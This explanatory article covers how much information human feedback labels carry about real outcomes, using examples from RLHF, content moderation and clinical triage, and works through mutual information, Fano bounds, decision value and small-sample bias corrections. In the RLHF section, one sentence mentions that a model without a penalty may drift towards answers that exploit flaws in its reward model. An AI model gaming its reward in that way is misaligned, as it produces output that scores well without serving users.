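# Measuring how much information human feedback labels carry about downstream outcomes

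## Feedback labels, outcomes and what it means for one to inform the other

Human feedback labels record people's judgments of things such as an AI model's answer, a post on a social network or the condition of a patient in an emergency department. Companies train AI models on these labels, platforms use them to remove posts, and hospitals use them to decide who sees a doctor first. In each case, someone acts on the label as though it revealed a fact beyond the judgment itself. Statisticians, information theorists and clinical researchers have all worked on measuring how much labels reveal about such facts.

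A programmer reads a short program written by an AI model and approves it. The next week a customer runs the program, and it works or it crashes. The approval is the label, a recorded human judgment of one item. The programmer is the rater, the person who gives the label. Raters can also be paid annotators, users, moderators or clinicians. Whether the program works is the outcome, the later or independently checked fact that the label should indicate. Often people can't observe the outcome directly or don't want to wait for it, so they measure a proxy outcome instead, such as whether the program passes a test suite (a set of inputs paired with the results a correct program should give). A program can pass every test and still crash on a customer's input.

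Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need raters if the true answer were available for every item. Measuring how much a label tells us about an outcome therefore depends on a limited set of items that have both.

### The rater as a noisy channel

In communication theory, a noisy channel turns a true state into a signal with some probability of error. *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing* (Lahouti and Hassibi, 2016) models each online worker as a noisy channel, described by the probabilities P(v|u) of giving answer v when the right answer is u. For the programmer, u is "works" or "fails" and v is "approve" or "reject".

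Suppose the programmer judges 1,000 programs, and customers later run all of them.

| | Program works | Program fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Rater rejects | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all programs that work, 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5. Sensitivity and specificity come from diagnostic testing, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives their standard definitions. Sensitivity is the share of working programs that the rater approves, 400 out of 500, or 0.8. Specificity is the share of failing programs that the rater rejects, 300 out of 500, or 0.6. Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the outcome, (400 + 300) / 1,000, or 0.7.

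Sensitivity and specificity together describe this channel completely, but accuracy alone does not. Lahouti and Hassibi use two simple channels, either of which could produce the same accuracy of 0.7. In a symmetric channel, the rater errs equally often in both directions, here 30% of the time. In a "spammer-hammer" channel, some workers always answer correctly and the rest answer at random, so a crowd with 40% of the first kind and 60% of the second also has an accuracy of 0.7. The programmer in the table fits neither channel, since the errors lean towards approval.

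A label carries information about an outcome when learning the label changes the probability of the outcome. Before the programmer reads anything, a program has a 50% chance of working. After an approval the chance is 400 out of 600, or 67%, and after a rejection it is 100 out of 400, or 25%. If the programmer had approved 600 programs at random, about 300 of them would have worked, and the chance would have stayed at 50% whether a program was approved or rejected. Mutual information measures the average size of this shift in bits.

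The 67% is the label's positive predictive value, and unlike sensitivity and specificity it depends directly on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the same rater judges programs from a weaker AI model, only 100 of whose 1,000 programs work, the rater approves 80 of the working programs and 360 of the 900 failures. Accuracy falls to 0.62, below the 0.9 achieved by rejecting every program unread. But an approved program has an 18% chance of working, nearly double the 10% rate for all programs, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a label is informative.

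Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but note that in practice both can drift with the population. This caveat matters more for human raters than for blood tests, because a programmer who has rejected forty programs in a row may well judge the forty-first differently. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how strict the rater is. A rater who becomes more lenient will approve more of the working programs and more of the failing ones, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity without any change in the rater's skill.

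The rater also never sees the outcome, only signs of it, such as tidy code or a plausible explanation. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) splits the channel into two stages, from what people want to an internal judgment and from that judgment to the recorded signal. No more information can get through than the narrower stage allows, and the same limit applies if the first stage starts from the outcome. For example, a programmer may notice that a program will fail only on very large files, but if the form offers only "approve" and "reject", the observation is lost. The item itself may also lack enough information to settle the label, however careful the rater is. Harvey and colleagues reserve the word "impossibility" for such items.

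### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of their ratings scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence, which starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any new answer a numerical score meant to reflect what raters would think of it. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise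 it may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

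The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. This is a serious gap when the outcome is whether a program works, because no point on the scale separates working programs from broken ones. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If two programs both crash, the rater still picks one, and the stored record looks the same as a choice between a working program and a broken one. To test such a label against the outcome, an analyst has to know whether each program worked. Pairs in which both worked or both failed give no evidence about whether the rater can pick the correct program.

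Users of chat applications can often give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is closer to the approval in the table. Some early projects asked raters to mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers then reduced the marks to a plain choice for training.

How soon anyone can check the outcome depends on the task. A computer can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with a key within seconds or minutes of the label, though both checks are proxies for what the user needed. Advice about a tenancy dispute proves good or bad months later, outside the conversation, and the developer will rarely hear of it. For most open-ended answers, the developer therefore has no outcome to compare with the label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, since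 people label under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

### Content moderation

When a reviewer at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, judges that a post breaks the company's rules, they also mark which rule. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes how the company uses these decisions to train the software that searches for similar posts.

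In content moderation, the outcome that ultimately matters is harm. Meta ranks posts for review by how likely they are to lead to harm online or offline, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers, however, label whether a post breaks a rule, which a second reviewer can check within hours or days. Violence or a suicide may happen weeks after a post, and even then nobody may be able to establish what the post contributed. Rule-breaking is therefore a proxy outcome for harm, and how good a proxy it is depends on how well the company wrote its rules.

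Even the check on whether posts broke the rules consists of more labels. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company estimates the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which the table calls positive predictive value. People relabel a sample of the posts Meta acted on, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, and Meta acknowledges that they make mistakes. The sample contains no posts that Meta left alone, so Meta cannot use it to estimate how many violations the original reviewers missed.

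Prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content, does cover the posts left up, but it too depends on labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels a daily sample of views, and the team validates its work on a "gold set" of items with trusted labels. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labeled the samples, so the actual prevalence may not have changed.

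### Clinical judgment

In medical triage, a nurse or doctor sorts emergency patients by urgency, and the label determines how long each one waits. The label should indicate whether the patient would have come to harm by waiting longer. Nobody can observe this outcome. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* explains that researchers would have to delay treatment to find out, which would be unethical. Researchers instead use the judgment of an expert panel or signs of severity. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, for example, uses admission to a ward or intensive care, death within 12 hours and death within 30 days.

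These proxies can miss triage errors that later care corrects. For example, a nurse may fail to recognize anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, but a colleague may catch it in time. If the patient survives and avoids intensive care, the missed case does not count as a triage failure. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* raises this problem about many validation studies.

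Other clinical labels have an outcome that is hard to dispute. For the "Surprise Question", which Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) review in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, clinicians say whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next year. Twelve months later, there is a record of whether the patient died. *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty* shortens the window to one month and three months, the periods that matter for hospital decisions about escalating treatment or calling in palliative care. However, answering "no, I would not be surprised" is weaker than predicting that the patient will die, because a clinician might be unsurprised by a death they thought had only a one-in-three chance of happening.

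The time between a label and the check against the outcome can affect whether the two agree. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* asks researchers to report this interval and any treatment given during it, because the disease may get better or worse and make a correct judgment look wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* considers a few days reasonable for a chronic disease but problematic for an acute one. Where the outcome takes time to appear, it recommends a minimum follow-up period for every patient. Software has a smaller version of this problem, because a program that was correct when it was approved can break when someone updates a library it depends on.

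### Labels that report a fact and labels that express a taste

All of this assumes that some fact outside the label can make it right or wrong. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A computer can check the letters, but readers decide for themselves whether the poem is any good. A rater who prefers one poem has not made an error if another sells better.

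*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that a rater's judgment can play. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decision about how the system should behave counts because of who made it.

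Each role changes what a measurement of information could mean. When labels are evidence about a fact, the table applies as it stands. When they are evidence about a community, the outcome is a proportion. If 30% of users find a joke offensive, a rater who is offended and a rater who is not have both reported honestly, and each label is a single sample from that community. Under the extension model, the outcome is what the designers would have said. Under the authority model, there is no independent outcome for the label to predict. One can still ask the separate questions of whether the same people would choose the same way tomorrow and whether they are later glad of their choice.

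Real instructions tend to mix the roles. Coyne quotes the guidance for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Truthfulness can be checked against facts, but helpfulness depends partly on who is asking, and harmlessness could mean following company policy, community standards or the rater's own sense of the word. A single preference between two answers combines all three, and nobody can tell afterwards how much of it concerned the facts. Coyne recommends that developers split the task into separate dimensions and treat each according to its kind. This is close to a precondition for comparing labels with outcomes, because raters need to record whether an answer is correct separately from which answer they prefer.

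The distinction also affects how to interpret agreement among raters. Agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same item, which can be computed without knowing the outcome. Predictive validity is how well the label predicts the outcome, and it can be low even when agreement is high if the raters are all misled by the same tidy-looking code.

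## How many bits a label can carry about an outcome

The programmer's approval raises a program's chance of working from 50% to 67%, and a rejection lowers it to 25%. Information theory measures these shifts in bits. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, starts from surprisal, which is −log₂ p for an event of probability p. Surprisal is one bit for a fair coin landing heads, three bits for an event with a probability of 1/8, and zero for a certain event.

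Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome Y before anyone learns it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A yes/no outcome has an entropy of one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when one is more common. If 90% of programs work, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a label L reduces that entropy:

I(Y;L) = H(Y) − H(Y|L)

Here H(Y|L) is the entropy of Y that remains once the label is known, averaged over the possible labels. The calculation for the programmer's 1,000 programs is as follows.

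1. Half the programs work, so H(Y) = 1 bit.
2. An approved program has a 0.667 chance of working, which leaves 0.918 bits.
3. A rejected program has a 0.25 chance of working, which leaves 0.811 bits.
4. The programmer approves 60% and rejects 40%, so H(Y|L) = 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.876 bits.
5. The label therefore carries 1 − 0.876, or about 0.12 bits.

So an approval or rejection removes about an eighth of the uncertainty about whether a program works.

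### Accuracy, base rates and bits

Suppose the AI model improves until 900 of its 1,000 programs work, and the programmer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The programmer now approves 720 working programs and 40 failures. An approved program has a 95% chance of working, and a rejected one has a 75% chance. The entropy of the outcome is 0.469 bits before seeing the label and averages 0.421 bits afterward, so the label carries about 0.05 bits, less than half as much as before the model improved. Because the programmer's accuracy has risen from 0.70 to 0.78, a team that tracked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that its labels were getting better.

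Most of that drop occurs because the outcome is less uncertain to begin with at the new base rate. The label still removes 10% of the uncertainty, compared with 12% at the old base rate.

A rejection at the new base rate also makes the outcome harder to guess, because a 75% chance is less certain than a 90% chance, but it is still informative. Benish measures the information in a single result by its relative entropy, Σ p(y|l) log₂ [p(y|l) / p(y)], which compares the probabilities before and after the result and is never negative. By this measure, a rejection provides 0.13 bits and an approval 0.02. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.05 bits.

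If both outcomes are equally likely and the rater errs equally often in both directions, the information per label is I = 1 − H₂(p) bits, where p is the rater's accuracy and H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p. A rater who is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits per label, one who is right 70% of the time 0.12 bits, and one who is right 90% of the time 0.53 bits. Near chance, the information grows roughly with the square of how far accuracy exceeds 50%, so going from 60% to 70% quadruples it.

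### Limits on what anyone can extract from labels

The data-processing inequality implies that processing labels cannot increase the information they carry about an outcome. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for a Markov chain Y → L → T. If T depends on the outcome Y only through the labels L, then the mutual information I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;L). T could be a majority vote, a cleaned-up dataset or the output of a model trained on the labels alone.

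This limit assumes that the reward model receives only the label, but in RLHF it usually receives the program too. The limit then becomes the information that the label and the program jointly carry about the outcome, I(Y;L,X), where X is the program. That can be much higher, since the text of a program often determines whether it works. L also stands for the whole set of labels. A reward model trained on 10,000 labels that are each 70% accurate may be more than 70% accurate on a new program, because random errors partly cancel out. The inequality does rule out recovering information that is absent from all of the data. If raters never react to a bug that appears only on very large files, and nothing else in the training data points to it, a better training method won't help the reward model detect it.

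Fano's inequality converts bits into a minimum error rate. For two equally likely outcomes, Scarlett and Cevher give it as

P(error) ≥ H₂⁻¹(1 − I)

where H₂⁻¹ finds the error rate, between 0 and 50%, that has the given entropy. The programmer's 0.12 bits give a minimum of 29.5%. Simply believing every label produces an error rate of 30%, so no cleverer rule for using that one label could do much better. The result assumes that the guess depends on the outcome only through the label, and it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

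When the outcomes are not equally likely, Fano's inequality is H₂(P(error)) ≥ H(Y|L). For the programs with a 90% success rate, this gives a lower bound of 8.5% on the error. The bound is not always achievable. Here, the lowest error possible using the label is 10%, which comes from predicting success every time.

With M equally likely possibilities, a simpler form applies:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

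Suppose a program has a bug on one of its 1,024 lines. Finding the line with 90% reliability takes at least eight bits of information, and therefore at least eight yes/no answers from someone who is never wrong. If each answer is right only 70% of the time and the errors are independent, it takes at least 68 answers. Scarlett and Cevher point out that the simpler form gives no useful limit for a yes/no outcome, where M = 2.

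Cao uses the simpler form to set a floor on how well a system can learn from human feedback. The system has to work out which of M clearly different things a person wants, and the person can convey at most C bits. If a right choice has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, the average loss is at least 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M. With M = 1,024 and C = 3, the floor is 0.6. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself lower the floor. This is correct for the system in the theorem, which acts on one feedback signal plus its context and has a fixed capacity. It does not extend to a team that asks five people about the same item, because five independent signals can convey more than one. Using the formula also requires measuring C.

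### What a second label adds

Conditional information is what a label adds when other data are already available:

I(Y;L₂|L₁) = H(Y|L₁) − H(Y|L₁,L₂)

L₁ may be an earlier label, a risk score or an AI model's own confidence. The chain rule then gives the total for both:

I(Y;L₁,L₂) = I(Y;L₁) + I(Y;L₂|L₁)

If a second programmer judged the original 1,000 programs with the same sensitivity and specificity, and made mistakes independently of the first, both would approve 400 programs, of which 80% work. They would disagree on another 400, of which 40% work, and both would reject 200, of which 10% work. The two labels together would carry 0.23 bits, so the second would add about 0.10 bits to the first label's 0.12.

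Scarlett and Cevher show that when errors are independent in this way, the total information the labels carry about the outcome cannot exceed the sum of what each carries separately. If both outcomes are equally likely, it therefore takes at least 19 labels with 60% accuracy to match one label with 90% accuracy.

Shared errors further reduce the gain from a second label. If the same tidy layout misleads both programmers, the second label mostly repeats what the first showed. If they always give the same label, their agreement is perfect but the second label adds no information.

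Benish works through a clinical example with 1,057 patients who might have had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Doctors diagnosed a clot in 190 of them, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis was 0.680 bits before any test. A clinical index that sorted patients into low, moderate and high risk based on their history and examination provided 0.111 bits. A blood test for a protein called D-dimer provided 0.125 bits. Together they provided 0.197 bits, so the blood test added 0.086 bits to the index, and 0.483 bits of uncertainty remained. These figures are averages, and the two tests together can still be very informative about some patients. For those with a low index and a negative blood test, the chance of a clot fell from 18% to 0.9%.

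Two labels can also carry more information together than the sum of their separate amounts. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two random bits and an outcome that depends on whether they match. In software, one reviewer might report the date format a program writes and another the format it reads. If two formats are equally common, neither report alone gives any information about whether the program works, but together they determine it. Whether a second label is worth paying for therefore depends on the first label, not only on the second label's accuracy.

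Knowing who gave a label can matter as much as getting another label. In the "spammer-hammer" model of a crowd, reliable workers always label correctly and the rest guess at random. If 40% of workers are reliable and there are two equally likely outcomes, a label from an unidentified worker carries 0.12 bits about the outcome. If the analyst knows which workers are reliable, a label carries 0.40 bits on average.

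### Direction and stakes

Mutual information can be the same whether labels usually match the outcome or usually contradict it. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time about a balanced set of programs provides 0.53 bits per label, the same as one who is right 90% of the time. An analyst who knows the rater is usually wrong can reverse the labels, but a developer who trains on them without reversing them will teach the model to write broken programs. A bit count is therefore safe to use only alongside sensitivity and specificity, or at least a check that approved programs work more often than rejected ones.

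The number of bits also doesn't depend on what the outcome is worth to anyone. Benish notes that news of the death of a patient who had a 50% chance of survival carries one bit, the same as the result of a coin toss. Medical researchers have long known about this limitation. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) traces the idea of patient and doctor as a communication channel to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who wanted to maximize the expected benefit of a diagnostic process. They proposed mutual information as a "quasi-utility", a substitute to use when the real benefits and costs are too hard to estimate.

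### Decision value

When someone can estimate the benefits and costs, they can measure a label's worth directly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal goes with each outcome and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The value of a signal V is

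IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

where R(V) is this person's expected payoff with the signal and R(∅) is their expected payoff without it.

Suppose a user gains 1 point by accepting a program that works, loses 1 point by accepting one that fails, and gets nothing by declining. The user should accept any program with more than a 50% chance of working. If 90% of programs work, a program labeled as rejected still has a 75% chance of working. The label carries 0.05 bits but has no decision value, because the user should accept the program whatever the label.

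If accepting a failure loses the user 5 points, accepting a program is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 83%. The user then declines the rejected programs, so the same label becomes useful. The payoffs below are for 1,000 programs.

| Programs that work | Cost of accepting a failure | Bits per label | Payoff without labels | Payoff with labels | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
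| 50% | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.05 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.05 | 400 | 520 | 120 |

A label's value is exactly its mutual information with the outcome for someone who must state a probability for each possible outcome and whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the one that happened. Every change in probability matters to that person, but a user who can only accept or decline benefits only from changes that cross their threshold for accepting.

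People who collect labels often don't know what decisions others will base on them. For this situation, Guo and colleagues use an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell, in which one signal is more informative than another if it allows at least as high a payoff in every possible decision. For a yes/no outcome, checking every threshold between 0 and 1 is enough. They did this for five image models that predicted heart problems from chest X-rays, and one model outperformed the others at every threshold. Many pairs of signals cannot be ordered this way. For example, a lenient rater's labels may be better than a strict rater's when failures do little harm, but worse when failures do serious harm.

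### Adding to what people already use

A signal is less valuable to someone whose decisions already reflect it. Guo and colleagues define the agent-complementary information value of a signal V, given existing decisions D, as

R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

The value of adding information V to existing decisions D is the payoff from the best use of both, minus the payoff from the best use of D alone. D can be people's decisions and V an AI model's predictions. If the two are swapped, the difference is the value of adding a human label to an automated system.

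To estimate it, they take a set of items for which they have D, V and the outcome, and then follow these steps:

1. Train one predictive model to estimate the probability of the outcome from D and V together, and another to estimate it from D alone.
2. For each item, choose the decision with the highest expected payoff under each model's probability.
3. Score both decisions against what actually happened.
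4. Average the difference between the two scores.

The method depends on good probabilities. Guo and colleagues prove that if the combined model is well calibrated, nobody could gain much by systematically swapping its decisions for others. But good calibration is not sufficient, because a model that gave every item the base rate would be perfectly calibrated and would give every signal a value of zero. The estimated value can also vary with the choice of model. On their X-ray data, three standard methods produced values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same information, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

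They also applied the framework to data from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. People's unaided judgments provided only about 15% of the value available from all the recorded information, while an AI model's predictions provided about 65%. When people saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer, the revised judgments provided only about 30%. On the chest X-rays, where blood tests served as the outcome, the radiologists' reports and each AI model provided information the other lacked, so a human label can be worth collecting even when a model's predictions are more informative overall.

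The main experiment tested whether complementary value predicts which AI model will help people most. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the sale prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labeled two of them, the year of remodeling and the quality rating, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first model had the higher complementary value because it used facts that people could not interpret.

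Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each fact had changed the prediction, and another group saw highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people tended to miss. The table shows how much the AI reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction only | With effect of each fact | With effects and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher complementary value | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
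| Lower complementary value | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all three displays, the model with the higher complementary value reduced error by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The model with the higher value was clearly better only with the highlights, and slightly worse without them. Complementary value is therefore best read as what an ideal user could gain, and is a poor guide to what people will gain from seeing only a prediction.

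A reanalysis of 34,783 judgments from another study supports the same interpretation. AI advice on census questions had a higher complementary value than advice on questions about cities, but reduced people's errors less than half as much.

### Bits and seconds by question format

The format of a question limits how many bits the answer can carry. An approval or a choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a choice among four carries at most two. Forcing a graded judgment into a yes or no can discard information the rater has. Benish describes data on the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test with results in six grades. Reducing the six grades to positive and negative lost about a third of the information for most starting probabilities of disease.

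Richer questions take longer to answer, so it is often more useful to compare bits per second. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching a computer to tell positive words from negative ones. They timed people answering the selection and ranking questions, and used simulated raters based on human scores to count how many questions the computer needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column below multiplies the number of questions by the time per question.

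| Question | Maximum bits | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

The 6.9 bits come from the 120 possible answers to the ranking question. The published figure of about 4.3 bits does not match the paper's own formula. Ranking needs the fewest questions, but for sets of four words it takes slightly more total time than picking one word. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated the information per second for other set sizes, ranking did best with ten words and picking with three. They also found that different response times could change which method is better, so a slower ranking screen might favor picking.

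These maximums measure information about the classifier, the rule that separates positive words from negative ones in people's judgments, not about an outcome. Ranking programs would reveal more quickly what programmers believe about code, including any mistaken belief that tidy code works. But whether four programs work is four yes/no facts with at most four bits of entropy, so no ranking can provide 6.9 bits about it. If the times for words carried over, labeling the four programs separately would take about as long as ranking them. The ranking would then add information about the outcomes only if the programs that raters placed higher were more likely to work, and raters who skimmed all four would provide less than the format allows.

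## Estimating a label's information from paired data

The bit counts for the programmer assume that the 1,000 programs are the whole population. A real team has only a sample, and its proportions differ by chance from the true ones. If the team has both a label and an outcome for every sampled item, it can estimate how much information the label carries about the outcome in six steps.

1. Define the outcome, and how long to wait for it, before anyone looks at the results.
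2. Draw items at random from the population in which people will use the label.
3. Record every label before the rater can learn the outcome.
4. Count how often each label occurs with each outcome, and calculate the mutual information from these proportions.
5. Subtract the upward bias expected for a table and sample of that size.
6. Test whether chance could explain the result, and give an interval.

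Choosing the outcome early matters because a program can fail in many ways. A team could count crashes on the first day, crashes within a month or complaints from customers. If the label is pure noise and the team tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" link. The base rate also depends on how long the team waits, since more programs will have crashed after a month than after a day, and the number of bits changes with the base rate.

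A team that is short of failures may collect 500 working and 500 failing programs. The programmer's label carries 0.12 bits in such a sample, but only 0.05 bits in everyday use if 90% of the programs there work. The team can still estimate sensitivity and specificity from the sample and recalculate with the real base rate, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same in everyday use. Dropping the items that raters marked "unsure" usually makes the label look better than it is, because those items tend to be the hardest. Keeping "unsure" as a third label is safer. The calculations below assume that the team knows every outcome, which it won't if nobody runs the rejected programs.

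### Why small samples exaggerate information

The plug-in estimate puts the observed proportions into the formula for mutual information as if they were exact. Suppose 50 of 100 programs work, and a rater approves 50 of the 100 at random. On average, 25 of the approved programs will work, but the number could easily be 23 or 27 by chance. Either result gives a plug-in estimate of 0.005 bits, although the label carries no information. Chance imbalances in either direction raise the estimate, so they don't cancel out, and the average estimate over many samples is above zero.

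*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that plug-in entropy, which is computed from observed frequencies, is too low on average. The function −p log p is concave, so random error in the estimated p lowers its average value. With K possible values and n independent items, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information equals H(L) + H(Y) − H(L,Y). The joint entropy H(L,Y) has the most possible values and therefore the largest shortfall, and subtracting a number that is too low gives a result that is too high. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three shortfalls for a table with r rows and s columns:

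bias ≈ [(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / (2n ln 2) = (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

For a yes/no outcome, the expected bias is as follows.

| Label | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.007 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| Five-point scale | 0.029 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Eight-point scale | 0.050 bits | 0.005 bits |

A yes/no label that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits of information about the outcome. With 100 items, bias raises the estimate by a quarter. On a five-point scale, the bias with 100 items is itself 0.029 bits. A team that tests an eight-point form and a yes/no form on 100 items each will therefore tend to prefer the eight-point form, even if neither is informative.

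Bâ illustrates the problem with an invented motor insurance portfolio that has three age groups and four levels of claim severity. Age carries 0.014 bits about severity, but with 100 drivers the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.043 bits, three times the true value. In 500 simulated samples of each size, subtracting the bias brought the average estimate close to the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 drivers and finds that it makes little difference for samples of 500 or more. Those cutoffs suit tables with about a dozen cells, and larger tables need the correction at larger sample sizes too.

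The older Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), adds (m − 1)/(2n) nats to each entropy separately, where m is the number of values that occur in the sample. If every cell of the table contains at least one item, this gives the same answer as Bâ's formula. But if one cell of a yes/no table is empty, the correction terms cancel, leaving the information estimate uncorrected. This is appropriate only if that combination can never occur, not if it is merely absent from the sample.

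Neither correction can fix an estimate from a table with too few items per cell. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that plug-in entropy is reliable only when the sample is much larger than the number of possible values. In one group of sparse tables in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the plug-in estimate averaged 2.59 bits and the Miller–Madow estimate averaged −1.15 bits, although mutual information is never negative. A corrected value slightly below zero is normal for a weak label, but a value far below zero is a sign that the team should merge some cells or collect more data.

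### Tests and intervals

Multiplying the plug-in estimate in bits by 2n ln 2 gives a statistic for testing whether a label carries any information about the outcome. If it carries none, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. For a yes/no label and outcome, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The mean of this distribution already includes the plug-in bias, so the test needs no correction. Bâ shows that correcting the estimate doesn't change the test's result if the threshold moves by the same amount, despite saying earlier that the correction avoids false positives.

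If a sample of 100 programs had the same proportions as the programmer's original 1,000, the statistic would be 17.3, far above the threshold. Weaker labels take more data to detect. With 100 items split evenly between success and failure, the test would detect a 60%-accurate label only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 items.

When some cells contain few items, a permutation test is safer than the chi-square approximation. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the items, which destroys any real link with the labels, and recalculates the information. The p-value is the share of several thousand shuffles that give an estimate at least as high as the original. *Estimating mutual information and multi-information in large networks* uses shuffled gene-activity data to check whether continuous measurements have been sorted into too many bins. There are too many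 if the estimate from shuffled data, corrected for sample size, differs from zero by more than its error. The same check works for ratings from a 0–100 slider.

The estimate also needs an interval, because a significant result doesn't show how informative the label is. The mutual information is the average of log₂ [p(l,y) / (p(l)p(y))] over all items. In the programmer's table, this term is 0.42 for an approved program that works, −0.58 for an approved program that fails, −1 for a rejected program that works and 0.58 for a rejected program that fails. The terms have a standard deviation of 0.57 bits, and the standard error is approximately that figure divided by √n. With 1,000 programs, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.16 bits. With 100, it runs from 0.01 to 0.23, so the team would know that the approvals are informative but not whether they remove 1% of the uncertainty or nearly a quarter.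 The approximation is unreliable for labels with almost no information, because all the terms shrink toward zero and the interval becomes too narrow.

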